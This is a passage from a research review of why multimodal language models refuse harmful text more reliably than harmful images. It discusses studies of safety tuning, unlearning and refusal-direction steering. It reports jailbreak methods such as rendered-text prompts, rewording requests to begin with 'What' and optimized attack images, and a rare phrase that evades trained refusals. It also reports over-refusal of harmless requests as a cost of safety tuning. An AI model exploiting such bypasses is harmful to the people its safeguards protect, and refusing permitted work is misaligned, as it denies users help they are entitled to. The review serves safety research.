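The coverage explanation is that a model refuses reliably only on the kinds of input its safety data covered. If so, adding harmful pictures to the safety tuning of an adapter-based model should close the gap, even with the encoder still in place. Also, a native model whose refusal examples were all text should still have a gap.

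The claim that most refusal examples are text is not well documented. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, state as background that multimodal models usually inherit their safety from the text backbone, with little safety training on other inputs. This is true of LLaVA, whose training on images contained no refusals. For newer models it is mostly a guess, because developers rarely disclose what their safety data contains.

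The claim about cues has better support. In *Risk-Adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Park, Seo and Choi (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?", which is a harmless question about a chair and a harmful one about a bomb. The model's activations for pictures of ordinary and dangerous objects were hard to tell apart. Adding a short written description of the picture helped separate them, but a typed instruction to be careful didn't, so LLaVA seems to need words before it treats a dangerous object differently from a chair. The picture still mattered, since the description and picture together separated the two kinds better than the description alone.

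### Adding harmful pictures to the safety data

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, February 2024) was an early test of the first prediction. It introduced VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 pictures and about 3,000 instructions with answers. The 977 harmful pictures each have one instruction, with an answer explaining the problem. The 1,023 harmless pictures each have two instructions, a harmless one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers.

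The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training data, which took less than an hour on two graphics processors. They also tuned the same model on a text-only safety dataset and the same 5,000 examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered without a refusal phrase.

| Harmful requests | Original LLaVA | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
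|---|---|---|---|
| Typed (AdvBench) | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Typed, with an added order to agree | 78.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| Typed, with a harmless picture | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful picture | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| Rendered text (FigStep) | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0.0% |

The original model refused plain typed requests about 84 points more often than requests rendered as images. Text-only tuning widened the difference to 87 points, and tuning on VLGuard removed it. The typed and rendered requests come from different benchmarks, so these differences aren't strictly gaps between input types. VLGuard also worked when the researchers mixed it into LLaVA's regular training on pictures, even though it made up only 0.3% of the data. MiniGPT-v2, which has a different backbone, improved a little less, with its rate of unsafe responses to harmful pictures falling from 87.3% to 12.4%.

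Safety tuning also increased over-refusal. The original LLaVA declined 8.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Tuning on VLGuard alone raised this to 58.4%, and adding the 5,000 ordinary examples brought it down to 19.2%. That is still more than double the original rate, but it is below the 26% that Vicuna, the text backbone, declined before image training.

One row of the table fits the coverage explanation poorly. Text-only tuning barely helped when users typed a harmful instruction next to a harmless picture, even though the harm was in the words. This looks more like the attachment explanation, in which the mere presence of a picture disrupts refusals. One could stretch the coverage explanation to fit by saying that the text-only data never paired a refusal with a picture. The comparison with AdvBench is also inexact, because these instructions refer to what the picture shows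 and may be less blunt.

A more basic problem is that the VLGuard result is consistent with both explanations. Fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights, so the backbone can presumably learn to refuse pictures even if their activations lie far from those for text. The result shows that a model with an encoder can learn to refuse pictures, but not why it failed to refuse them before fine-tuning.

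### What the tuned models learned

Later work also casts doubt on whether VLGuard taught LLaVA to recognize harmful pictures. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that over 80% of the harmless typed questions in VLGuard begin with "what", and that only harmful ones begin with "share". A LLaVA-1.5-7B whose training included VLGuard gave unsafe answers to 0.23% of VLGuard's harmful test questions, down from 64.25% for the original model. When the researchers reworded each question to begin with "What", the rate rose to 24.66%. When they tried three such rewordings per question, at least one drew an unsafe answer for 54.98% of the questions. Rewordings that didn't begin with "What" had little effect.

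The same trick worked in reverse, as the tuned model declined 4.48% of the harmless questions but 91.76% when they began with "Share". The pictures didn't change, so the first word of the typed question accounted for much of the apparent safety. This supports the claim that models learn to refuse from whatever cues their training examples contain. It also weakens the evidence that safety tuning on pictures closes the gap, because a model that refuses in response to the word "Share" hasn't learned much about pictures.

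The VLGuard-tuned model refused harmless questions much more often when they came from outside VLGuard. Chen and colleagues also used *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset of 100,788 examples, each with a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The tuned model's unsafe rate on the harmful questions was 14.34%, against 46.42% for the original. But it declined 68.68% of the harmless questions, against 14.72% for the original, which would make it hard for a developer to release.

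Chen and colleagues had more success with unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful material instead of pairing it with a standard refusal. Their best version pushed the activations for harmful inputs toward a random vector. Its unsafe rate on VLGuard was 1.29%, rising to 10.18% with three "What" rewordings, and it declined only 7.56% of harmless questions beginning with "Share". About 94% of its answers to harmful questions were irrelevant, and only 4.75% were refusals, slightly fewer than the original model gave. The training therefore nearly solved the problem as measured by unsafe rate, but didn't increase refusals.

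The training data may not need to be about safety. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. None of the training examples concerned safety, but attacks through pictures succeeded less often afterward, and the largest gains came from training that included images. Including images in training may therefore help models decide which instructions in a picture to follow, which is a broader skill than refusing.

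### Text-only training that reaches pictures

If a lack of picture examples were enough to cause a gap, text-only training shouldn't be able to close it. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found a kind that nearly did. They applied unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B using typed examples only, and changed only the backbone. The quantity that training minimized was

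L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + D

where L_harm is the usual penalty for failing to produce a given harmful answer and L_refuse the penalty for failing to produce a refusal. The minus sign makes training increase L_harm, so the harmful answer becomes less probable. D measures how far the model's behavior on harmless requests has moved from the original, and keeps it useful.

Text-only unlearning did at least as well as safety tuning with pictures. On two sets of attacks that combine pictures and text, it cut the unsafe rate from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a varied set of harmful picture examples gave 7.9% and 6.8%, while fine-tuning on FigStep pictures alone hardly helped (61.1% and 38.2%).

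Zong and colleagues' text-only data had almost no effect on the model's responses to pictures, probably because it trains something different from what unlearning trains. Their examples taught the model to refuse certain inputs. Unlearning also makes harmful answers less likely, and the backbone writes its answers in words whatever form the request took. Training on outputs may therefore carry over between types of input when training on inputs doesn't.

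The protection seems to be thin, however. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the text-only unlearning on three adapter-based models with related backbones and different connectors. Unsafe answers to FigStep's rendered requests fell below 5% in all three. The researchers then rendered harmful requests in 11 other styles, such as role-play and academic framing, and recovered up to 58–69% of the behavior that unlearning had suppressed. (They also give a rate of 19.2% for this attack, presumably from the stricter of their two measures, which ignores garbled answers.)

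They also ran the experiment in reverse, using harmful picture examples for unlearning and typed requests for testing. Here the connector seemed to matter. LLaVA, whose connector is a small network that converts each image feature separately, still gave harmful answers to 10 of the 72 typed requests (13.9%). IDEFICS, which feeds image features into the backbone at many layers, gave 7 harmful answers (9.7%), and InstructBLIP, which compresses every picture into 32 tokens, gave 2 (2.8%). If the connector does affect how well refusals carry over from pictures to text, coverage can't be the whole explanation. But these counts are small, and the models also have different encoders.

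### Refusal directions taken from text

Another way to test whether pictures can reach a refusal learned from text is to leave the weights alone and change the activations. D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction from typed prompts, by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts that a model answered from the average for harmful prompts that it refused. They then applied it to pictures:

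h′ = h + α (r · h) r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for an input with a picture. The formula amplifies the activation's existing component along r, with α setting the strength. If this component is larger for harmful pictures than for harmless ones, the model should start refusing the harmful ones.

That is roughly what happened. When three models were asked to caption pictures, the change made them refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones at the great majority of layers, without using any multimodal safety data. But it also made them refuse many harmless pictures. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the harmless ones. The activations for pictures had a large component along r whatever the pictures showed, so amplifying that component pushed all of them toward refusal.

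To remove this common component, the researchers gave the models plain images in random colors, averaged the activations, and subtracted that average from the activation of each real picture. Suppose a harmful picture scores 6 along r, a harmless one scores 4, and the colored images average 5. Without the subtraction, both real pictures look like requests to refuse. After it, they score 1 and −1. The final method, MARS, strengthens only positive scores and uses typed prompts to pick the layer automatically. Eight colored images worked almost as well as 128.

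| Model | Harmful pictures refused, original | Harmful / harmless refused, no re-centering | Harmful / harmless refused, re-centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 97.1% / 99.2% | 68.1% / 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 72.8% / 63.9% | 70.4% / 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 97.9% / 14.8% | 78.5% / 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 66.4% / 5.3% | 51.1% / 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 26.4% / 4.0% | 43.3% / 1.3% |

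None of the unmodified models refused more than 0.5% of the harmless pictures. Their low refusal rates on harmful pictures are not too alarming, because the models only had to describe them, and describing an unpleasant picture is often acceptable. MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%, but the other four models lost no accuracy.

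A more telling experiment used pictures of harmful activities from the HADES benchmark. With the benchmark's original, openly harmful typed instructions, Molmo2 refused 89.4% of the requests. When the researchers kept the pictures but replaced the instructions with a neutral request to explain how to perform the activity shown, it refused 17.2%. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate fell from 94.7% to 62.0%. MARS then raised the rates under neutral wording to 92.0% for Molmo2 and 98.3% for Qwen3-VL. The models could evidently refuse these requests, and their activations for the pictures contained some signal of harm, but without harmful typed words that signal was often too weak to produce a refusal. The text direction also worked on video, raising Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe videos with harmless typed requests from 28.8% to 88.2%.

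Qwen3.5, which Alibaba describes as natively multimodal although it has a vision encoder, lost 31.2 points when the wording became neutral. The older Qwen3-VL lost 32.7. The coverage explanation predicts a gap of the usual size in a native model only if that model learned refusal from text, and nobody outside Alibaba knows which inputs Qwen3.5's safety tuning covered.

### Harmless words, harmful pictures

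In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (September 2026), Xiao, Cui and colleagues studied requests whose text is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only with the picture. They call the loss of safety in such cases cross-modal safety drift. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests with the harm in the text and 53.3% of those with the harm in the picture.

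Failure to perceive the danger in an image accounts for only a minority of the model's failures. In a review of 200 failures, 37% of the answers ignored the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model recognised the danger and answered anyway. For instance, when asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", it correctly identified a firearm and then gave the tips.

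The researchers next compared requests with the same picture and underlying intent, but openly harmful wording in one version and harmless wording in the other. In both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions had similar activations in most respects but differed sharply along the refusal direction. In related work, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeSteer* that requests with the harm in the picture lay closer to harmless requests than those with the harm in the text did. They paired typed requests with a blank image, so the presence of a picture can't explain the difference.

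Xiao and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of pictures received 3.0% of the attention to the image. This is weak evidence, since a picture usually has far more tokens than a short question, and the researchers compared successful refusals of text with failures on pictures.

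Their main experiment transfers a signal from one kind of input to the other:

v = mean activation for refused harmful text − mean activation for picture requests wrongly answered

Adding v to the requests that Qwen3-VL had wrongly answered made the model more likely to begin with a refusal. The effect was strong in layers 19 to 30, where adding a similar vector also made the model refuse harmless questions. At layer 16, v affected the risky requests much more than harmless ones. The researchers think layer 16 registers the risk and the later layers carry out the refusal.

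They then refined the layer-16 vector on 300 harmful and 217 harmless examples, without changing the model's weights. Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on SIUO, a benchmark in which the text and picture are each harmless but dangerous together, and from 28.6% to 8.2% on FigStep. The unrefined vector had already lowered the rates to 25.1% and 12.6%, so most of the benefit came from the transferred signal. The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, which wouldn't happen if the model were simply refusing more often. On a harder set of harmful pictures with harmless text, the model still failed 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%.

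Xiao and colleagues also tried ShiftDC, the correction that Zou and colleagues designed to remove the shift a picture causes. For Qwen3-VL, it lowered the unsafe rate on SIUO only from 46.7% to 42.5%, and it raised the rate on a similar benchmark from 56.7% to 86.5%. For Gemma, it lowered the SIUO rate somewhat more, from 68.9% to 57.5%. ShiftDC should have helped much more if the shift were the main reason for these failures. The requests contain no harmful words, so there is little refusal for such a correction to restore. This is probably the hardest result to reconcile with the attachment explanation, at least in its simple form.

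### How far the two explanations conflict

Supporters of the attachment explanation can reasonably reply to D'Incà and colleagues that the need for re-centering is itself a sign of misaligned representations. A plain colored square contains nothing to refuse, yet it moves the activations far along the direction that separates refused text from answered text. If pictures and text shared one representation, the activations would need much less correction.

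The reply is right that the misalignment exists, and it is severe in Molmo2. But the component that images share lies in the direction of refusal, which doesn't explain why these models refuse too little. Zou and colleagues found the opposite shift, toward permissiveness, in LLaVA-1.5, so the direction may depend on the model or the layer. D'Incà and colleagues also tested no encoder-free model for comparison, so the misalignment may not come from the encoder.

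The two explanations are largely compatible. Under both, the backbone can refuse, but images reach the layers involved in refusal without reliably triggering it. Safety data determines which inputs a model learns to refuse, and the model's design may determine how far its representations of images are from its representations of those inputs. The greater that distance, the more extra safety examples the model would need. This would explain why researchers can lower the rate of unsafe responses either by narrowing the modality gap without adding safety data, as with ReGap, or by adding safety data without changing the encoder.

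Training on VLGuard's safety data cut LLaVA's unsafe rate on FigStep from 90.4% to zero, while ReGap hardly changed the rate in a similar model. Even allowing for the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues found, a developer who wants an adapter-based model to refuse harmful pictures should start with safety data.

The two explanations differ mainly on whether a natively multimodal model would have a safety gap if all its refusal examples were text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's refusals largely carried over from text to speech. This suggests that such a model would have little gap, which favors the attachment explanation, but only if GPT-4o's safety tuning contained little speech.

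## The view that closer integration costs safety, and the tests of early-fusion models

Neither explanation so far gives a reason why one network for text and images should refuse less often than a text model with an encoder attached. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a possible reason in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*. They studied unified models, which generate images as well as interpret them. Developers build most of these from finished text models, and Peng and colleagues think that the training that merges the two abilities weakens refusals the text model had already learned. If so, the unified model should refuse less often than the original text model even when the user only types.

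### The benchmark and its judge

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues assembled Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests, and ran it on 16 models. Two of these handle only text, three accept images but write only text, and eleven are unified. The requests cover seven tasks, and each model attempted the ones it supports:

- 630 typed requests with no picture, extended from AdvBench
- 467 harmful pictures with a harmless typed question, from HADES
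- 454 harmless pictures with a harmful typed question, expanded from VLSafe
- 455 pairs in which both the picture and the question are harmful, from VLGuard
- 314 pairs that are dangerous only in combination, extended from SIUO
- 390 typed requests for a harmful image
- 229 requests to edit a harmless image into a harmful one

The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which labels every answer twice. It first writes a short summary of what the user was trying to achieve, and with that summary in view it labels the answer unsafe, safe or refused. "Refused" requires an explicit refusal with nothing harmful after it. It then labels the answer again without knowing the request, as either safe or unsafe. The two labels catch different failures. An instruction to disconnect a red wire looks harmless until the judge knows that the panel carries high voltage, while a gory description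 is unsafe whatever the user asked for. An answer must pass both checks:

safe rate = (1/N) × Σ [ cᵢ is "safe" or "refused", and oᵢ is "safe" ]

where cᵢ is the label given with the request in view, oᵢ is the label given without it, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Human experts agreed with the first kind of label 94.4% of the time and with the second 93.7%. Agreement was higher on typed requests, at 97.6% and 95.6%. The researchers repeated part of the judging with a much larger model from the same family. On typed requests, its labels matched the small judge's in 95.3% of cases, and the share of unsafe answers hardly changed (21.7% and 22.2%). The larger model was stricter about pictures. For Bagel, an open unified model, the unsafe share on pairs with a harmful picture and a harmful question rose from 31.4% to 42.0%. The text results, on which the argument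 rests, are therefore the most reliable part of the benchmark.

### Losses on typed requests

Five of the unified models started from text models that Alibaba had already trained to refuse. The table compares each unified model with its original text model on the 630 typed requests.

| Unified model | Text backbone | Backbone's safe rate | Unified model's safe rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
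| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 89.4% | −8.7 |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 66.0% | −32.1 |
| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 51.4% | −46.7 |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5% | 87.6% | −8.9 |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5% | 79.7% | −16.8 |

All five became less safe, and with 630 requests none of these drops is plausibly noise. The requests included no pictures, so the drops can't be directly caused by an encoder's output or by a lack of harmful pictures in the safety data. Something about the training changed how the backbone responds to text.

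Peng and colleagues looked for the change in the first token of each answer, since a refusal usually declares itself there ("I'm sorry" or "I can't"). A language model gives every possible next token a probability p, and entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Entropy near zero means the model is almost certain how to begin. The researchers also added up the probability of the tokens that signal a refusal, and computed a margin that is positive when those tokens beat the alternatives.

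| First token, 630 typed requests | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.971 | 0.857 | 0.287 |
| Total probability of refusal tokens | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.00002 |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |

They suggest that a model trained to generate varied material becomes less decisive, and that refusing depends on being decisive. Bagel fits this, since its probabilities are spread widely and almost none falls on a refusal. Tar-7B fits it less well. It still puts 86% of the probability on a single token on average, so it is nearly as decisive as its backbone, but it usually favors a token that doesn't begin a refusal. The loss of refusals and the flattening of the probabilities could be separate effects. (Tar also sometimes produced image tokens during text-only tasks, which the researchers take as a hint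 that the two kinds of output interfere.)

First tokens are an imperfect guide to whether an answer is safe. Bagel almost never begins with a refusal token, yet about half its answers were safe. The judge's "refused" label may also be unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B put 94% of its probability on refusal tokens, but the judge recorded explicit refusals for only 27.3% of the same requests. Either those tokens also begin other kinds of answer, or the judge labels many refusals "safe". Judged by the "refused" label, Show-o2 refused 51.9% of the requests, almost twice as many as its backbone, although it also gave more harmful answers. The safe rate is the better measure here because it doesn't depend on how the judge separates refusals from other safe answers.

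### Whether merging is the cause

Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel all began as the same text model and learned to generate images, but one lost 9 points of safety and another lost 47. Such different losses suggest that the damage to refusals depends less on merging text and image generation than on which data the developers used, how much of it they used, which parameters they changed and what they trained the model to predict.

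The order of the three models doesn't suggest that tighter merging does more damage, either. Bagel lost the most, yet its parts are merged fairly loosely. According to *UniSAFE*, the benchmark for unified models, Bagel processes understanding and generation separately and joins them only through shared attention.

General forgetting doesn't explain the order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.1%. Bagel kept most of that (66.7%) but lost nearly half its safety, while Show-o2 fell to 49.9% and stayed fairly safe. Some of Show-o2's safety may even come from its loss of knowledge, which would make it less able to give harmful help.

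A model can lose this much safety without being trained to generate images. When Lee and colleagues turned LLaMA-2 Chat into an adapter-based model that only interprets pictures, its unsafe rate on typed requests rose by 44 points, close to Bagel's loss, although the requests and the judge were different. Further training on data without refusals is enough to cause such a loss in a safety-tuned model. Peng and colleagues concede much of this in an appendix. They describe the decline as a property of current methods for building unified models, say that they haven't isolated a single cause, and note that developers generally don't repeat safety tuning after the merger.

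Janus-Pro provides a more direct check. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, a text model without safety tuning, and Janus-Pro had no safety tuning either. Its safe rate on typed requests was 63.5%, close to the 64.8% of DeepSeek-VL-Base, an image-reading model with the same backbone and no safety tuning. Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which had a safe rate of 97.8%, and count the difference among the signs that merging makes models less safe. But DeepSeek-VL-Chat had safety tuning, so DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer match.

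| Safe rate | DeepSeek-VL-Base | Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request alone | 64.8% | 63.5% | 97.8% |
| Harmful picture, harmless question | 33.4% | 32.3% | 83.3% |
| Harmless picture, harmful question | 61.0% | 46.0% | 66.7% |
| Both harmful | 68.1% | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Harmful only in combination | 88.5% | 80.3% | 90.8% |

On typed requests, the safety loss attributed to merging shrinks from 34 points to 1.3, well within noise. The same holds for harmful pictures with harmless questions. Janus-Pro looks 15 points worse when a harmful question accompanies a harmless picture, and somewhat worse on the combined cases, so merging may have reduced safety there. Part of that difference could again be competence, because a raw model that often fails to follow the question will also fail to answer some of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-VL-Base scored 23.6% on MMLU, about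 what guessing would give, and 49.0% on MMBench, a test of questions about pictures, where Janus-Pro scored 66.7%.

UniSAFE found a much smaller gap between the same models. On its typed requests, Qwen2.5-VL, which can't generate images, gave unsafe answers 48.7% of the time. The rates for Janus-Pro, Show-o2 and Bagel were 50.3%, 54.1% and 54.5%. Merging therefore added at most 6 points, against 47 for Bagel in Uni-SafeBench. The prompts probably explain the difference. Peng and colleagues extended AdvBench, whose requests are blunt, and Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.7% of theirs safely. UniSAFE placed each harmful element in an ordinary-looking context so that simple filters wouldn't catch it. Qwen2.5-VL already failed about half of those requests, so merging had less room to make the results worse. At least in these models, merging seems to weaken mainly the refusals of blunt requests.

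Results from commercial models also count against the strong form of the view. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an overall safe rate of 94.6% on the five Uni-SafeBench tasks it could attempt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 87.2% on all seven, while the best open model that attempted all seven scored 67.9%. A unified model can evidently be fairly safe, but it is less clear whether that safety comes from the network itself, because outside filters may contribute. In UniSAFE, most of Gemini 2.5's refusals came from the system around the model.

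The evidence still supports the narrower claim that developers who turn a safety-tuned text model into a unified model should expect it to lose some refusals unless they take steps to keep them. This claim hardly applies to models trained on text and images together from the start, because they have no earlier refusals to lose.

### Chameleon and Emu3

Only two of the open models in Uni-SafeBench, Chameleon and Emu3, belong to that group. Both are early-fusion models that turn images into tokens.

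Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emu3*, trained their model from scratch on text, images and video, and took only the architecture from Meta's Llama 2. Peng and colleagues list "Llama-8B" as its backbone, which would make Emu3 a text model with images added later, but the developers' paper rules this out. Their comparison with other models also lists no pretrained language model for Emu3. The developers enlarged the model's vocabulary to hold visual codes, and a picture of 512 × 512 pixels takes 4,096 tokens. The first stage of pretraining mixed text and images, and the second added video. Each visual token counted half as much as a text token in the loss, so that pictures wouldn't dominate.

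*UniSAFE* reports that Meta included safety examples when it fine-tuned Chameleon, then tested the result on 20,000 crowd-sourced prompts and in 445 sessions in which people tried to make it misbehave. Wang and colleagues mention no safety data for Emu3, and Peng and colleagues don't mark it as safety-tuned. Wang and colleagues describe training Emu3 on picture descriptions mixed with plain text, then on questions and answers about pictures. They used human preferences only to make generated images more attractive and closer to the prompt.

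| Uni-SafeBench task | Chameleon: refused | Chameleon: safe | Emu3: refused | Emu3: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request alone | 45.6% | 99.8% | 2.1% | 17.3% |
| Harmful picture, harmless question | 94.4% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 22.1% |
| Harmless picture, harmful question | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.1% | 24.9% |
| Both harmful | 98.5% | 98.9% | 2.0% | 53.8% |

Two models of the same broad design are at opposite ends of the benchmark. Early fusion doesn't make a model refuse, since Emu3 hardly ever does, but it doesn't prevent refusals either, which counts against the view that integration makes them hard to instil. The obvious difference between the two models is safety tuning, as the coverage explanation would predict, though they also differ in data, developer and much else. Emu3 is a poor example of merging making a model less safe, because there is no sign that it was ever safe.

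Chameleon's record looks much less impressive given its low usefulness. It scored 24.5% on MMBench, the lowest of any model that took the test, and Peng and colleagues conclude that it refuses indiscriminately. They didn't test it on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so its over-refusal rate is unknown. But its results on the pairs that are harmful only in combination strongly suggest that it refuses most questions that come with a picture. Detecting the danger in these pairs takes some reasoning. Gemini explicitly refused 13.1% of them, while Chameleon refused 93.0%, and an otherwise weak model is unlikely to have detected the danger so much more often.

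The results for these two models therefore don't establish whether early fusion closes the gap. Chameleon is so close to completely safe, and Emu3 so far from it, that a real difference between inputs would be hard to detect. For Chameleon, even the sign of the gap depends on the measure. It refused 45.6% of typed requests and 94.4% of harmful pictures, a gap of −48.8 points that would make it far stricter with pictures. Its safe rates differ by only 0.9 points, because it gave harmless answers to most of the typed requests it didn't explicitly refuse.

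The subtraction isn't valid in any case, because the tasks contain different requests. The typed requests are mostly blunt demands in the style of AdvBench, while those with harmful pictures pair a scene from HADES with an innocent question. A model could do better on one set because its requests are easier to recognize, or because misunderstanding them leads to a harmless answer. Emu3's 53.8% on pairs where both parts are harmful shows how much this matters. Harm in both parts should be easier to notice than harm in one, but Emu3 refused only 2.0% of these pairs, so nearly all of its safe answers were something other than refusals.

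The same problem affects a broader claim by Peng and colleagues, that harmful words trigger leftover refusals in unified models where harmful pictures don't. Their example is JanusFlow, another DeepSeek model, whose safe rate was 50.5% when both the words and the picture were harmful and 19.3% when only the picture was. Its refusal rate was 7.3% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, so most of the 31-point difference came from harmless answers, not refusals. The two sets of requests also came from different sources.

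UniSAFE matches its text and image requests more closely. It starts from a single description of each harmful outcome and turns it into both a typed request and one rendered as an image. None of the 13 models tested on both gave more unsafe answers to the rendered version. Bagel's unsafe rate was 54.5% for typed requests and 46.1% for rendered ones, and Janus-Pro's fell from 50.3% to 22.6%. The models could be safer with images, or they could just be reading them poorly. The clearest case of poor reading is Show-o, the predecessor of Show-o2, whose unsafe rate on rendered requests was 0.0%. UniSAFE scores a refusal as 0 and a harmless answer as 1, and Show-o averaged exactly 1.00, so it must have given harmless answers to essentially all the requests rather than refusing them. The 13 models don't include Chameleon or Emu3.

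### Conflicting results for Chameleon

Wu and colleagues found Chameleon far less cautious, with the nearly equal unsafe rates for text and images reported earlier. It also gave harmful answers to 67.8% of 500 requests from VLSafe. Peng and colleagues took their harmful questions about harmless pictures from VLSafe too, but judged 0.4% of Chameleon's answers unsafe in context. Ordinary differences between judges could not explain that gap. Perhaps the two teams used different versions of the model or formatted the prompts differently.

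If the higher figures are right, they are the best available sign that an early-fusion model treats pictures and text evenly, because rates near 50% could show a gap if there were one. But this version of the model was very weak. It answered only 6.0% of questions correctly on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday photographs, compared with 61.8% for LLaVA-OV.

The two models' internal activations, by contrast, are evidence against the attachment explanation. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognize harmful inputs from the activations at various layers. In LLaVA-OV, which has an attached encoder, classifiers at layers 16 and 20 also worked on inputs where only the picture was harmful. In Chameleon, classifiers at the later layers exceeded 90% accuracy when the text was harmful, but classifiers at every layer failed when only the picture was. The attachment explanation would predict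 better results for Chameleon, since its pictures and words pass through the same network from the first layer. Chameleon's weak image understanding, suggested by its RealWorldQA score, may explain the failure. Still, sharing one network evidently doesn't guarantee that a model represents a harmful picture in the same way as a harmful sentence.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) report results that support the view that Chameleon is relatively cautious. Given 80 harmful typed requests, the 7-billion-parameter version refused 77.5% and gave unsafe answers to 2.5%. The 30-billion-parameter version refused 98.8% and gave no unsafe answers. They also found that Chameleon often refuses harmless instructions.

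Their main experiments tested the smaller model against deliberate attacks. Images optimized to defeat its refusals succeeded for 70% to 71% of the requests, and optimized text succeeded for 64%. The difference is five or six requests out of 80, too few to conclude that the model is more vulnerable to images. This is some evidence that this one model is about equally vulnerable to both, but it is limited because every harmful request was typed and an optimized image is nothing like a photograph or screenshot that a user would send.

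A defense trained only on text also protected the model against images. With it in place, optimized images succeeded for between 0% and 4% of the requests, and optimized text for 10%. This transfer from text to images doesn't require a shared network, since Chakraborty and colleagues got a similar result from LLaVA, which has an attached encoder, by unlearning on text alone. In both cases the training targeted the model's internal representations or its outputs, rather than simply teaching it to refuse certain inputs.

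Rando and colleagues found a refusal direction in Chameleon using text inputs, but the same procedure failed with image inputs. This may mean that the model refuses images through a different internal mechanism. It may also be a side effect of over-refusal, because the procedure relies on the contrast between requests a model refuses and requests it answers, and there is little contrast when a model refuses nearly every image.

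### Refusals learned in words and images generated anyway

Unified models can also produce harmful images. In Uni-SafeBench, none of the open unified models explicitly refused any request to generate one. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' design, in which the image-generation mode has no ready way to decline. The safe rates were still roughly 64% to 76%, because weak models often drew something harmless. Results were worse for image editing, where Gemini produced an unsafe result for 45.4% of malicious edits, compared with 2.2% of harmful questions about harmless pictures.

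UniSAFE shows the same tendency in OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave unsafe text in reply to 6.2% of one set of typed requests and unsafe images in reply to 26.4% of a different set. Because the input is typed both times, this isn't a cross-modal safety gap as defined here. But it tests the same hope, that a model which handles text and images together will apply what it learned about one to the other.

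Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found in *Modal Aphasia* that such transfer can fail for ordinary knowledge. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory, once as an image and once as a written description. The images got about 6% of the details wrong and the descriptions 45%. The same happened in a controlled experiment with two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. The researchers taught each model the faces of 600 invented people by training only its language backbone, so everything it learned was in the same set of weights. Given a name, the models could then draw the right face, but they did little better than guessing when asked to describe the person's hair or eyes in words.

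The researchers then ran an equivalent test for safety, with pictures of feet standing in for harmful content. They first taught Janus-Pro to associate such pictures with a rare phrase, "secondary balance units". Next they trained it, in text, to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept other requests. The finished models refused 89% of plain requests for feet and none of the harmless requests, but they refused only 24% of requests that used the rare phrase. When the researchers started the model directly in its image mode, skipping the point at which it could refuse, it still drew feet well, so the training had not removed its ability to draw them.

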